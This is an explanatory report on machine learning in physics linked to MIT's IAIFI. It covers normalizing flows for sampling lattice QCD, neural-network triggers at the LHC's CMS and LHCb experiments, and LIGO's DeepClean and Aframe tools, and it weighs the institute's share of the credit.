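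Physicists can also keep every sample and take a weighted average. Some samples then count for very little, and the effective sample size (ESS) measures how much this reduces the usefulness of the set. The ESS, as a fraction of the number of samples, is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. For weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, the average is 2, its square is 4, and the average squared weight is 5.5. The ESS is therefore 4/5.5, or 73%, so the four samples are as useful as about 2.9 perfect ones.

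Both corrections work only if the run is long enough and the flow can produce every configuration that the target allows. A flow trained on its own samples may miss a region of the target, such as the configurations with a particular topological charge, and no weight can correct for configurations that never appear.

### Building in gauge symmetry

The gluon field contains a redundancy that physicists call gauge symmetry. Applying a different SU(3) rotation at every grid point and adjusting the links to match changes the numbers in a configuration but not its action or its physics. About a quarter of those numbers describe only the choice of rotations.

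In *Equivariant flow-based sampling for lattice gauge theory* (2020), Kanwar, Albergo and colleagues built gauge symmetry into the flow. If the starting distribution is symmetric under gauge transformations and every layer is equivariant under them, the flow's density is exactly symmetric too.

To make such a layer, they multiply a link U by a chain of neighboring links S that leads back to its starting point. The product W = US is a closed loop. Under a gauge rotation Ω at that point, the loop becomes ΩWΩ†, where the dagger marks the inverse rotation, and the rotations at all other points cancel. The layer changes the loop with a function h that satisfies

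h(ΩWΩ†) = Ω h(W) Ω†

and then recovers the new link as U′ = h(W)S†. For SU(3), h can change the eigenvalues of the loop matrix, which no gauge rotation affects. Neural networks decide how to change them, using as input only other quantities that gauge rotations leave alone.

In the 2020 tests, models with the symmetry learned their targets, and models of similar size without it failed under the same training. This is unusual in machine learning, where more computing power tends to beat built-in knowledge. In the 2026 review *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, Shanahan, Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues argue that lattice QCD is an exception because it has so many symmetries, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

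### From toy theories to QCD

The 2019 paper tested flows on a theory whose field is a single number at each point, using two-dimensional grids from 6×6 to 14×14. Training could continue until a flow reached any chosen autocorrelation time, so sampling no longer slowed down near the critical point. The paper acknowledged that this shifts the difficulty to the training.

The 2020 paper tested the flow on a two-dimensional version of electromagnetism that has a known exact solution, using a 16×16 grid. At the finest spacing, HMC needed about 15,000 steps to produce a sample whose topological charge was effectively independent of its starting value. Another standard method, heat bath, needed about 4,000, and the flow needed about 10. After accounting for the computation in each step, Kanwar and colleagues found the flow 1,500 times more efficient than HMC and 200 times more efficient than heat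 bath. These ratios exclude training and apply only to topological quantities. For quantities that depend on a small patch of the field, both older methods were more precise.

Later that year, *Sampling using SU(N) gauge equivariant flows* (2020) extended the method to the SU(3) matrices of QCD, still in two dimensions. Quarks were the next obstacle because they bring the determinant of an enormous matrix into the probability of each configuration. Physicists estimate this determinant with extra random fields called pseudofermions. Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022) designed flows for these fields too in *Gauge-equivariant flow models for sampling in lattice field theories with pseudofermions*.

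With these pieces, the group sampled QCD itself for the first time. *Sampling QCD field configurations with gauge-equivariant flow models* (Abbott, Albergo and colleagues, 2022) used two types of quark on a 4⁴ lattice. The ESS was about 10%, compared with at most 0.01% for reweighting random fields. The 65,000 configurations were equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones, and the results agreed with HMC. Training the gluon part of the model took 21,000 steps of 512 samples each, or nearly 11 million configurations. The lattice was also very coarse, and HMC works well on lattices that coarse. The test showed that the method works in QCD but gave no reason to prefer it to HMC.

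Flows have improved since then, mostly on lattices of the same size. *Normalizing flows for lattice gauge theory in arbitrary space-time dimension* (Abbott, Albergo and colleagues, 2023) describes the four-dimensional design more fully. In *Progress in Normalizing Flows for 4d Gauge Theories* (Abbott, Boyda and colleagues, 2025), each layer learns which loops to transform, which raised the ESS from 20% to almost 80% on a 4⁴ lattice without quarks. Komijani and Marinkovic at ETH Zurich also tested their SU(3) flows on a 4⁴ lattice in *Normalizing flows for SU(N) gauge theories employing singular value decomposition* (2025). Current QCD calculations use lattices of around 50⁴, which have about 24,000 times as many points.

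### The scaling objection

The main reason to doubt that flows will reach such sizes is simple. Suppose the flow makes a small error in each region of the lattice. If distant regions are nearly independent, their weights multiply, and so do their effective sample sizes. Abbott, Albergo and colleagues (2022), in *Aspects of scaling and scalability for flow-based sampling of lattice QCD*, give the rule for a fixed flow that moves from volume V₀ to a larger volume V:

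ESS(V) = ESS(V₀)^(V/V₀)

If a flow has an ESS of 0.9 on one block, doubling the lattice in all four directions gives 16 blocks and lowers the ESS to 0.9¹⁶, or 0.19. Doubling it again gives 256 blocks and an ESS of about 2 in a trillion, so the computer would have to draw about 500 billion configurations to get the equivalent of one good sample. An ESS of 0.5 over 256 blocks would require an ESS of 0.997 on each.

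In the same paper, Abbott and colleagues reply that the rule assumes nobody retrains the flow or improves its design. It also applies to making a lattice physically larger, not to dividing the same volume more finely. Typical QCD lattices are only about 4 to 10 correlation lengths wide, a correlation length being the distance over which parts of the field influence each other. Abbott and colleagues conclude that there is no obstacle in principle.

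Even a four-dimensional lattice only four correlation lengths wide in each direction holds 256 blocks one correlation length wide, although blocks that small are not really independent. Finer grids add another difficulty. In *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale*, Iso and Wang (2026) cite earlier tests in a simple theory, where the training needed for a given efficiency grew extremely rapidly as the grid became finer.

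The 2022 paper also argues that results on how flows scale in toy theories are a weak guide to how they scale in QCD, because the two need such different networks. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the case for flows, because the 1,500-fold gain came from a toy theory.

Their best argument is historical. Around 2001, physicists extrapolated how much computing time HMC would need and concluded that calculations with realistically light quarks would be out of reach for years, a barrier they called the "Berlin wall". Better algorithms soon made those calculations feasible. This shows that a bad scaling law can be overcome, but flows may not overcome this one.

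Other replies change the method. *Multiscale Normalizing Flows for Gauge Theories* (2024) proposes flows that handle short and long distances separately. Iso and Wang, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, question whether ESS is the right test, because many tiny short-distance errors can make the ESS very low without affecting the long-distance quantities that physicists usually want. In one exactly solvable case, two samplers had similar ESS, but one got a long-distance quantity wrong by 32% and the other had no bias in it. Iso and Wang therefore suggest applying an accept/reject test to only a few long-distance variables, then running ordinary HMC to repair the short-distance errors. In a two-dimensional theory, this test accepted about 80% of proposals on a 64×64 grid, where the ESS was below 0.1%. However, some bias remains if the HMC stage is short, and the correct distribution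 of the chosen variables must be known in advance.

Researchers have reached the largest lattices so far with a hybrid method, the "stochastic" flows that Wenger (2026) describes in *Machine learning for four-dimensional SU(3) lattice gauge theories*. These flows alternate network layers with ordinary Monte Carlo steps. They start from a lattice with an opening in its boundary, which lets the topological charge change easily, and gradually close the opening. Researchers have used them on a 34⁴ lattice at a fine spacing, without quarks. The network makes the procedure about three times faster, so the physics of the procedure accounts for much of the success.

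Wenger, of the University of Bern, judges that scaling up ordinary flows has been "very challenging" and that progress has slowed. Diffusion models are newer, and researchers have mostly used them for two-dimensional theories. Wenger's work avoids the problem by using a network to design a more accurate action, so physicists can use coarse grids, where HMC works well.

### Using flows to reduce noise

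In the first QCD paper, Shanahan's group predicted that the first practical use of flows would probably not be direct sampling, and so far they have been right. *Applications of flow models to the generation of correlated lattice QCD ensembles* (2024) uses flows to connect two very similar distributions, which is much easier than direct sampling.

Physicists can calculate many quantities in QCD from how an average changes when they add a small term to the action. For example, the change in the mass of a pion, a light particle made of a quark and an antiquark, gives the share of its momentum that its gluons carry. The effect is small and the statistical noise is large. With a flow, physicists can take configurations that HMC has already made, adjust each one slightly to fit the altered action, and compare the results before and after. Both sets of results come from the same random draws, so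 much of the noise cancels, and the weights again remove any bias.

The scaling rule still holds here, but the ESS falls far less. In their 2025 paper, Abbott, Boyda and colleagues trained a flow to an ESS of 99.7% on a 4⁴ lattice and then used it on a 12³×24 lattice, which has 162 times as many points. The rule predicts 0.997¹⁶², or about 61%, and they measured 58%. Without the trained flow, the ESS would have been below 0.1%. The flow cut the number of configurations needed for a given precision by a factor of 5 to 10, while roughly doubling the computation needed for each. By their accounting, it took about 4,000 configurations for the flow to save as much computation as its training had required, and they used 10,000.

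For very small changes to the action, the noise with a flow and the noise without one both grow in proportion to the volume, so the ratio between them stays about the same. Abbott, Boyda and colleagues (2026), in *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows*, confirmed this for glueballs, particles made only of gluons. They trained on a 4³×32 lattice and kept the full benefit on 16³×32. They also compared the total computing costs:

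| Calculation on a 16³×32 lattice | Reduction in variance | Net effect on computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Glueballs, without quarks | About 50 times | About 5 times more expensive |
| Glueballs, with quarks | About 10 times | Roughly equal |
| Gluons' share of the pion's momentum | About 10 times | About 8 times cheaper |

The glueball calculations gain less because the flow must run separately for each of the 32 time steps. Even with the same amount of computing, the version with quarks needs only a tenth as many configurations, which saves storage. For the pion, the flow runs once per configuration and adds little to a calculation that already takes a lot of computing. Training that flow took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

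Three months later, *Learning the generating functional for variance reduction in lattice QCD* (Abbott, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger reduction. A glueball calculation compares measurements of the field at two different times, and the group's earlier method removed noise from only one of those measurements. The new method removes it from both, so a perfect flow would leave no noise. The variance fell by a factor of more than 1,000 without quarks and more than 100 with them. By the March accounting, glueballs without quarks needed a reduction of about 250 times to break even, so the new method probably exceeds that threshold unless it needs much more computation per configuration. The group expects quantities that involve quarks directly, or larger regions of the field, to be harder for its current networks.

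### Flows against the standard methods

Flows do not yet beat HMC at generating configurations in any state-of-the-art QCD calculation. Kanwar and colleagues write that no machine-learning method of this exact kind was the default in such calculations as of late 2025. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (2026), from October, describes fully replacing HMC at current lattice sizes as "an open challenge".

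The eightfold saving for the pion also came from a calculation short of the state of the art. The lattice was fairly small, and the simulated pion was about four times as heavy as a real one, which makes the calculation easier. In that paper, Abbott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a significant advantage on large lattices with quarks, across a variety of quantities. The benefit hardly depends on volume, so a larger lattice is a less serious obstacle for this method than for direct sampling. Software is another obstacle, because machine-learning researchers mostly write in Python with standard toolkits, while lattice physicists use specialized codes tuned over decades for supercomputers.

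MIT News presents generative methods for lattice QCD as IAIFI's work in nuclear physics, which is only partly right. The original method dates from 2019 and the gauge-symmetric version from March 2020, five months before the NSF announced the institute. The second paper already had two co-authors from DeepMind, so IAIFI did not supply the original idea or bring the physicists and DeepMind together. It does have a documented share in the later work on extending the method to QCD and reducing noise, which is the part of this research closest to practical use. The papers on that work list IAIFI as an affiliation, and those from 2025 and 2026 acknowledge its NSF award, alongside support from the Department of Energy and others.

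## Selecting collisions in real time at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) use neural networks to decide which collisions to keep, and they can never recover the ones they discard. Lattice physicists, by contrast, can correct for an imperfect network afterwards. IAIFI members have worked on this problem at two LHC experiments, CMS and LHCb. Their clearest success is at LHCb, which now selects much of its data with a type of network that three of them invented.

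### Why most of the data is lost

The LHC sends bunches of protons through each other about 40 million times a second, or once every 25 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). An event is everything a detector records from one crossing. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) reports that the experiments' sensors produce more than 100 terabytes of data a second. That is too much to store, so each experiment has a trigger, a system that quickly selects which events to keep.

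CMS is one of the LHC's two general-purpose experiments. Its first stage of selection, the Level-1 trigger, keeps about 100,000 events a second, or one in 400, and has 3.8 microseconds to decide on each, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). The actual rate in 2023 was about 110,000 a second. A second stage, which runs on ordinary processors and GPUs, reduces this to about 5,000 events a second for permanent storage. About one event in 8,000 passes both stages.

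LHCb specializes in particles that contain beauty or charm quarks, and its trigger now consists entirely of software. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*. GPUs partly reconstruct about 30 million events a second and cut the volume of data by a factor of about 20. The remaining data stays in a buffer while the detector is being calibrated, and then CPUs reconstruct it fully and select what to store. Together, the two stages reduce the data rate from 4 terabytes a second to 10 gigabytes a second.

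### Fitting a neural network onto a chip

The Level-1 trigger at CMS has to work faster than ordinary computers can, so it runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new design. A normal processor works through a list of instructions, but engineers can lay out a whole neural network as one circuit on an FPGA.

Designing such a circuit by hand takes a specialist a long time. The free program hls4ml automates most of this work by translating a trained network into code that the chip makers' own tools turn into a circuit. In their paper *hls4ml*, Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to make the circuit small and fast.

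The first is to use fewer bits for each number. Networks normally store each parameter in 32 bits. With six bits, a parameter can take only 64 values, such as the multiples of 1/8 from −4 to 3.875, but the circuit that multiplies by it is much smaller. Rounding the parameters of a finished network can make it less accurate. Rounding them during training too usually works better, because the network can adjust to the rounding errors.

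Engineers can also prune the network by setting unimportant parameters to zero, which removes the corresponding multiplications from the circuit. They can then give each remaining multiplication its own piece of the chip, so that all the multiplications in a layer run at once. A new event enters the first layer while later layers are still processing earlier events. A network that takes 50 nanoseconds to process an event can therefore keep up with a crossing every 25 nanoseconds. If the chip is too small, one multiplier can perform several multiplications in turn, which saves space but takes longer.

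Schulte and colleagues measured the results on large commercial chips. In two of their three tests, the network has to identify which of five kinds of particle started a jet, a spray of particles that quarks and gluons produce. The third test uses photographs of house numbers. Each pair of rows compares a version with more bits to one with fewer.

| Task | Accuracy | Delay | Share of the chip's logic units |
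|---|---|---|---|
| Jets, from 16 summary quantities | 76.9% | 23 ns | 1.0% |
| The same, with fewer bits | 75.9% | 12 ns | 0.2% |
| Jets, from up to 64 individual particles | 81.4% | 65 ns | 7.3% |
| The same, with fewer bits | 80.3% | 60 ns | 3.0% |
| House numbers | 93.9% | 5,200 ns | 4.5% |
| The same, with fewer bits | 91.9% | 5,200 ns | 2.6% |

In the first test, reducing accuracy by one percentage point halves the delay and cuts the logic used by about three quarters. The second test is more realistic, because a trigger is unlikely to have the 16 summary quantities in time. The house-number network is small for image recognition, yet it takes longer than the entire Level-1 decision. Much larger networks may not compile at all. The circuits hls4ml produces are sometimes better than those experts wrote by hand, and at worst about half as good.

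By December 2025, the LHC experiments had used hls4ml to deploy three algorithms. One estimates the momentum of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, and the other two look for anomalies.

IAIFI's share of the credit for hls4ml is limited. Phil Harris, an MIT physicist who coordinates the institute's experimental physics, was one of the original developers, who published the first version in 2018, two years before IAIFI opened. The 2025 paper has 53 authors, three of them at MIT. *Real-time AI and Heterogeneous compute* also lists Harris as deputy director of A3D3, a separate NSF-funded institute for real-time AI. IAIFI may have supported later improvements, but it shares the work with many other groups.

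### Networks with a guaranteed response

The institute's contribution is easier to identify at LHCb. Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and Mike Williams listed the institute as their affiliation when they published their new design, and they acknowledged its NSF award.

Kitouni and colleagues wanted to select particles containing beauty or charm quarks. Such a particle typically travels up to about a centimeter before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products meet at a point some distance from the collision. The decay products also tend to have a lot of momentum at right angles to the beam. An ordinary network can learn to use both signs, but when the researchers trained one on simulated collisions, it also learned an unwanted rule, which was to reject the most distant decays. It learned this because very few heavy particles travel unusually far before decaying, while particles that hit the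 detector material often produce tracks that start far from the collision.

This improved the network's overall performance, but it was bad for physics because the longest-lived particles are often the most interesting to study. Some theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that live even longer, and nobody can include every possible new particle in the training data. The physicists therefore wanted a guarantee that the score the network gives a candidate would be monotonic in the distance, meaning that a greater distance would never lower the score if everything else stayed the same.

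They start with a network g whose score can change only so much when its inputs change:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ λ Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Mathematicians call λ a Lipschitz constant. The condition means that the slope of g in each input lies between −λ and λ. Now add λ times the sum of the inputs:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σᵢ xᵢ

The slope of the new function is

∂f/∂xᵢ = ∂g/∂xᵢ + λ ≥ −λ + λ = 0

So f never falls when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Its slope also can't exceed 2λ, which keeps f stable. If λ is 2 and a calibration error shifts one input by 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.4. Physicists can leave some inputs out of the added sum, which allows f to rise or fall as those inputs increase.

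The remaining problem is to keep g within its limit. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W. If input k changes by δ, the layer's outputs change by a total of at most δ·Σⱼ|Wⱼₖ|, where the sum adds the absolute values of the numbers in column k. In a network with m layers, keeping every column's sum at or below λ^(1/m) is enough, because the m factors then multiply to at most λ. For three layers and λ = 2, each column's limit is about 1.26. During training, the program scales down any column that exceeds this limit.

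The nonlinear step between layers usually replaces negative numbers with zero, which flattens the response for half of all inputs. With λ = 1, a network built this way can't reproduce even a function as simple as |x|. Kitouni and colleagues instead used an existing method that sorts each layer's outputs by size, which neither magnifies nor shrinks a small change.

In simulation, the resulting network selected heavy particles at a nearly constant rate once they had lived for more than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The tradeoff was a loss of a few percent of the total. Decision trees, the method LHCb used before, can also be monotonic, but their score changes in sudden jumps, which makes it harder to correct a measurement for what the trigger missed. The new network was also four times faster than the decision trees it replaced.

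LHCb adopted the design for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. The first stage uses it to evaluate pairs of tracks. According to *An Automated Bandwidth Division for the LHCb Upgrade Trigger* (2025), the general selections for single tracks and for pairs supply most of that stage's output. The second stage uses larger versions to find beauty particles that decay into two or three charged particles, and these selections take up the largest part of its output.

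Delaney and colleagues tested one of the second-stage networks on a simulated beauty decay left out of its training. The network kept more of the most distant decays than an unconstrained network of the same size, and did about as well on the rest. It still missed some at extreme distances because other inputs, which the physicists had not constrained, looked more like background. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) also describes the network as better than the decision trees of Run 2.

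This is the best evidence so far that IAIFI can advance physics and AI together, as the NSF wanted. A need in physics led to a general method, and Kitouni and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best results on standard tests in medicine and finance. But Williams had worked on LHCb's trigger since at least 2012, and would probably have helped build the new one even without the institute.

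### Keeping events that look unusual

Nearly all triggers select events with specific features. CMS had 141 such algorithms in its Level-1 trigger in 2024, and events that matched none of them were permanently discarded, so a new kind of particle could have appeared in those events without anyone knowing.

That year CMS began selecting data with two networks that flag unusual collisions. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes both. The networks are trained on "zero bias" data, which CMS records regardless of what happened in the collision, so the training doesn't rely on any theory of new physics.

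The first, AXOL1TL, is based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. It learns to reconstruct common events well but does badly on rare ones, so a large error is a sign of an anomaly. The Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger* explains that the network had only 50 nanoseconds to run, so the developers removed the half that does the reconstruction. Training pushes the compressed numbers toward zero for ordinary events, so the trigger uses the sum of their squares to detect anomalies instead.

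The 2024 version was tiny. According to a diagram from the CMS Collaboration, it took 57 numbers describing the event's missing energy and up to 18 particles and jets. It passed them through layers of 28, 15 and 8 units, with six-bit parameters. This required about 2,100 multiplications, and the circuit used around 2% of one chip's logic.

The second network, CICADA, works on data from before the trigger has identified any particles. It treats the energy in the detector as a coarse image of 252 pixels. CMS first trained a large autoencoder, then trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's error directly.

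CMS controls how many events each network keeps by setting several thresholds. In 2024, AXOL1TL kept about 450 events a second at the strictest threshold, 1,500 at the middle one and 3,800 at the loosest, according to the CMS Collaboration. The figures for CICADA were 250, 620 and 1,600. The two networks selected more than four billion events that year, including almost 740 million that no other Level-1 algorithm would have kept. Vami (2026) reports in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that these extra events took up less than 1% of the Level-1 trigger's total rate.

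AXOL1TL also took data in 2025 and 2026. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) describes the version introduced in 2025, which again uses the reconstruction error as its score. For most simulated signals, this version found more events than the previous one at the same trigger rate. It also did better than a standard trigger based on total jet energy while keeping fewer events. ATLAS, the other general-purpose experiment, has deployed its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, which is at an earlier stage. It keeps one event a second at Level 1, against a target of 500.

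MIT News credits IAIFI researchers with AI techniques that handle the LHC's data rates in real time. That description fits the LHCb work. At CMS, the institute's clearest link to the anomaly triggers is Harris's part in hls4ml, which turned both networks into circuits. The contact for AXOL1TL is Sioni Summers of CERN. In his slides, Harris emphasizes a different project, the upgrade of the Level-1 trigger for a more intense version of the LHC due to start taking data in 2030. The group helped develop a network for the upgrade that recognizes beauty quarks in 80 nanoseconds. Harris expects it to bring a 30–40% improvement in a future measurement of how the Higgs boson interacts with itself.

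### What the networks may discard or distort

An anomaly trigger is not designed around a particular theory, but both CMS networks are still more likely to select events with many particles, a lot of jet energy or a lot of missing energy, which ordinary triggers usually keep anyway. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) emphasized how little AXOL1TL's events overlapped with those selected by other triggers. But in the full count for 2024, other algorithms would have kept more than four fifths of the events the two networks selected.

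The networks could still miss new physics that looks much like an ordinary crossing. When CMS compared the scores of simulated signals and ordinary crossings, AXOL1TL gave a pair of top quarks the higher score 98% of the time. For a hypothetical process that produces many low-energy particles, it did so only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network can also make mistakes when conditions change. For example, if the LHC packs more collisions into each crossing than in the training data, the network starts to score ordinary events as unusual. CMS therefore monitors how often the networks select events, adjusts the thresholds to control that rate, and retrains the networks from time to time.

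As another check, CMS looked for known particles in the events AXOL1TL selected. The distribution of muon-pair masses had clear peaks at the masses of the J/ψ particle and the Z boson, and the rarer Z stood out more. So the score responds to real physics, though a muon trigger would have found both particles.

At LHCb the greater worry is distortion. Suppose a trigger keeps 90% of short-lived beauty particles and 60% of long-lived ones. Anyone who measures their average lifetime from the stored data will get too small a number unless they know both percentages. Simulations provide estimates, but LHCb also measures efficiency from real data, with a method described in *A framework and implementation for data-driven trigger efficiency estimation at LHCb* (2025). Beauty quarks are produced in pairs, so the trigger often keeps an event because of one of them, whatever happens to the other. Physicists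 take events that would have been kept without the decay they are studying, and count how many of those decays would have passed by themselves:

efficiency ≈ (events that pass both ways) / (events that pass without the decay)

If 1,000 events pass because of something else and the decay would also have passed in 800 of them, the efficiency is about 80%. The estimate is approximate because the two halves of an event are not completely independent. It also needs many recorded examples, so it can't give the efficiency for a particle nobody has seen. The monotonic guarantee is the better protection for such particles, but it doesn't prevent all distortion. *Neural network decorrelation in the LHCb topological b trigger* (Connaughton, May 2026) presents work on decorrelation, which generally means making a network's score depend less on quantities that physicists want to measure later.

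### Searches and discoveries by late 2026

The anomaly triggers have not led to a discovery. In August 2026 the CMS Collaboration wrote that it would have to analyze the new data further before drawing conclusions about physics. Vami calls a search of that data "the next step".

CMS has already completed an anomaly search on older data, which ordinary triggers had selected between 2016 and 2018. It looked for a heavy particle that decays into two jets with an unusual internal structure. Three of its five methods rely on an idea called classification without labels, which Eric Metodiev, Benjamin Nachman and Jesse Thaler, later IAIFI's founding director, published in 2017. Physicists take two mixed samples of real events, one of which may contain a larger share of the signal, and train a network to tell the samples apart. Let R be how much more likely a given event is under signal than under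 background. If the signal makes up a fraction a of the first sample and b of the second, the event is more likely in the first sample by a factor of

(aR + 1 − a) / (bR + 1 − b)

This rises with R whenever a is greater than b. A perfectly trained network therefore ranks events in the same order as it would if the training events had been labeled as signal or background. If there is no signal, the samples are alike and the network learns only noise.

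CMS tested the approach on a known particle, the top quark. The network picked out a group of jets with a mass of about 173 GeV, three prongs and a beauty quark, as expected for a top quark. In the actual search, none of the five methods found an excess above three standard deviations, and the usual standard for a discovery is five. The largest excess, at 2.9, is unremarkable for a search that covers many possible masses in several ways. All five methods were more sensitive than a general search for pairs of jets, but less sensitive than a search designed for one particular signal. Harris's slides list what appears to be the same search among the group's results, with limits on about 30 theoretical models at once.

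LHCb physicists have made a first discovery with their upgraded detector, according to *LHCb* (2026), a presentation from Nikhef, the Dutch national institute for particle physics. It is unclear how much the monotonic networks contributed, because LHCb has many other selections. No LHC experiment has found a new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012.

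## Finding gravitational waves in LIGO's data

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) can store all its data, unlike the LHC experiments, but the signals are extremely faint. Researchers with links to IAIFI have built three neural-network tools for LIGO. DeepClean subtracts noise, Aframe detects mergers, and GWAK looks for signals of unknown shape. Aframe has the clearest record in live operation. It contributed to 23 public alerts, though the standard searches also found all of those events.

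### What LIGO measures

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. LIGO has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. Each sends laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometer arms and compares the light reflected by mirrors at the far ends. A passing wave changes the relative length of the arms. The detector records this change over time as a fraction of the arm's length, called the strain.

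Even the loudest gravitational waves have the same effect as moving a mirror by about 10⁻¹⁹ meters, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton, according to *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025). Tides in the Earth and ground vibrations are about ten trillion times larger. LIGO hangs its mirrors from chains of pendulums to absorb most of the shaking, and control systems correct much of the rest.

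Some noise comes from the basic physics of the detector. Laser light arrives as separate photons, for example, and heat makes the mirror coatings jitter. The rest comes from the surroundings and the equipment, including the control systems. Better software can reduce some of this second kind.

Even a modest reduction in noise is valuable. If LIGO can detect a given merger 10% farther away, the volume of space it searches grows by a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33. Mergers are spread roughly evenly through nearby space, so LIGO should detect about 33% more of them.

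### A million predicted waveforms

Two black holes or neutron stars that orbit each other lose energy by giving off gravitational waves, so they spiral together. The waves rise in frequency and strength until the objects merge. General relativity predicts the shape of the signal for any pair of masses and spins, and the standard search compares the data with a large bank of these predictions, called templates.

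The computer first rescales the data so that the noise is equally strong at every frequency. It then slides each template h along the data d, multiplies the two point by point and adds up the products:

score(t) = Σₖ d(t + k) · h(k)

In pure noise, positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the data contains a wave of the same shape, most products are positive and the score builds up. Dividing the score by its typical size in noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio. Physicists also estimate a candidate's false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a score at least as high.

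This method works very well. In LIGO's fourth observing run, which began in May 2023, live searches reported more than 250 candidates. But *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search needs about a million templates and up to 1,000 processor cores. The number of templates will have to grow as the detectors improve at low frequencies. A template search can also miss a wave whose shape nobody has predicted.

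### DeepClean

LIGO has thousands of auxiliary sensors that monitor things like the power supply, the ground and the mirror controls. DeepClean uses eight-second segments of readings from a chosen set of these sensors to predict the noise that the monitored sources cause in the strain data, then subtracts it. The chosen sensors don't pick up gravitational waves, so the subtraction should leave real signals intact.

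Training requires no labeled examples. The main part of the loss compares the noise power S before and after subtraction at M frequencies:

J = (1/M) Σ √(S_after(fᵢ) / S_before(fᵢ))

A value of 1 means that the network has achieved nothing, and 0.5 means that it has halved the noise on average.

In *Noise Reduction in Gravitational-wave Data via Deep Learning* (2020), Ormiston, Nguyen and colleagues trained DeepClean, a neural network, on 1,024 seconds of Hanford data from 2017 and used it to clean the next 1,024 seconds. This increased the distance at which Hanford could detect a neutron-star merger by about 20%, which would mean a 73% larger search volume. However, LIGO's existing linear method, the Wiener filter, came within 1–2% of that distance, so the network added almost nothing for that kind of noise.

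Machine learning is more useful when two disturbances combine. The 60 Hz hum of the power supply mixes with slow signals from the mirror controls, creating noise at nearby frequencies that a linear filter can't remove. DeepClean removed this noise, though an earlier machine-learning method had already done so. The cleaning did not substantially increase the signal-to-noise ratio of simulated black-hole mergers.

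A larger test on 20 days of data from the third observing run (2019–2020) showed a clearer benefit. In *Demonstration of Machine Learning-assisted real-time noise regression in gravitational wave detectors*, Saleem, Gunny and colleagues (2023) added 54,000 simulated mergers to the data and ran a template search. The search recovered more of them from DeepClean's output than from the data LIGO had cleaned and published at false-alarm rates between two a day and one a century, but slightly fewer at even lower rates. DeepClean sometimes made the data noisier, so Saleem and colleagues recommended an automatic check that would restore the original data in those cases.

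DeepClean can deliver cleaned data within one or two seconds, and in 2023 the group was preparing it for live use. The review *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) describes tests on data from the second and third runs. It also covers a competing method, NonSENS, that can already subtract noise inside LIGO's real-time system.

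### Aframe

Aframe replaces the bank of templates with one neural network. *A machine-learning pipeline for real-time detection of gravitational waves* (Marx, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. Four times a second, the network takes 1.5 seconds of strain from both detectors and produces a single number that should be high if the data contains a black-hole merger. The software averages these numbers over one second, so that a brief burst of noise counts for less, and uses the highest average in eight seconds as the candidate's score.

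The researchers took the training noise from ten days of real data because simulated noise would lack "glitches", short bursts that often resemble mergers. They added simulated mergers to about 28% of the examples, starting with loud ones and gradually including fainter ones. In some other examples, they put a merger in only one detector, or a different merger in each, and labeled these as noise. This trains the network to distinguish mismatched signals from real waves, which reach both sites within about 10 milliseconds and look much the same at each.

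An obvious objection to the network is that a high score is hard to interpret. It isn't the probability that the signal is real, since 28% of the training examples contained a merger, while LIGO detects one only every two or three days. Unlike a template's signal-to-noise ratio, the score also has no known distribution in ideal noise.

LIGO's noise isn't ideal, though, so template searches have to measure their false alarms too. A standard way to do this is to shift the data from one detector by a second or more and run the search again. No gravitational wave takes that long to travel between the sites, so any apparent match in the shifted data must be a false alarm. If N of these false alarms score at least as high as the candidate in a total of T years of shifted data, then

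false-alarm rate = N / T

Marx and colleagues had about 18 days of test data from both detectors. Each new time shift between the detectors' data provides nearly 18 more days of background, so about 20 shifts provide a year. If three false alarms in that year rank above a candidate, its false-alarm rate is three a year, and an 18-day search should produce about 0.15 such false alarms on average.

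This answers most of the objection, because the calculation is the same for a network as for a template search. But one year of shifted data can't show that a false alarm happens less than about once a year. The method also assumes that noise at the two sites is unrelated, so it wouldn't account for a disturbance that affected both at once, such as a powerful lightning strike.

Measured this way, Aframe could detect pairs of black holes of 35 solar masses each in a larger volume of space than any of the four existing searches it was compared with. It roughly matched them for pairs of 35 and 20 solar masses, and did worse for lighter pairs. The comparison somewhat favors Aframe, because some of the other searches also cover objects outside its mass range, which reduces their sensitivity. In the test period, Aframe found all nine known mergers, eight of them with false-alarm rates below one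 a year. Its median reporting delay was 3.9 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for template searches.

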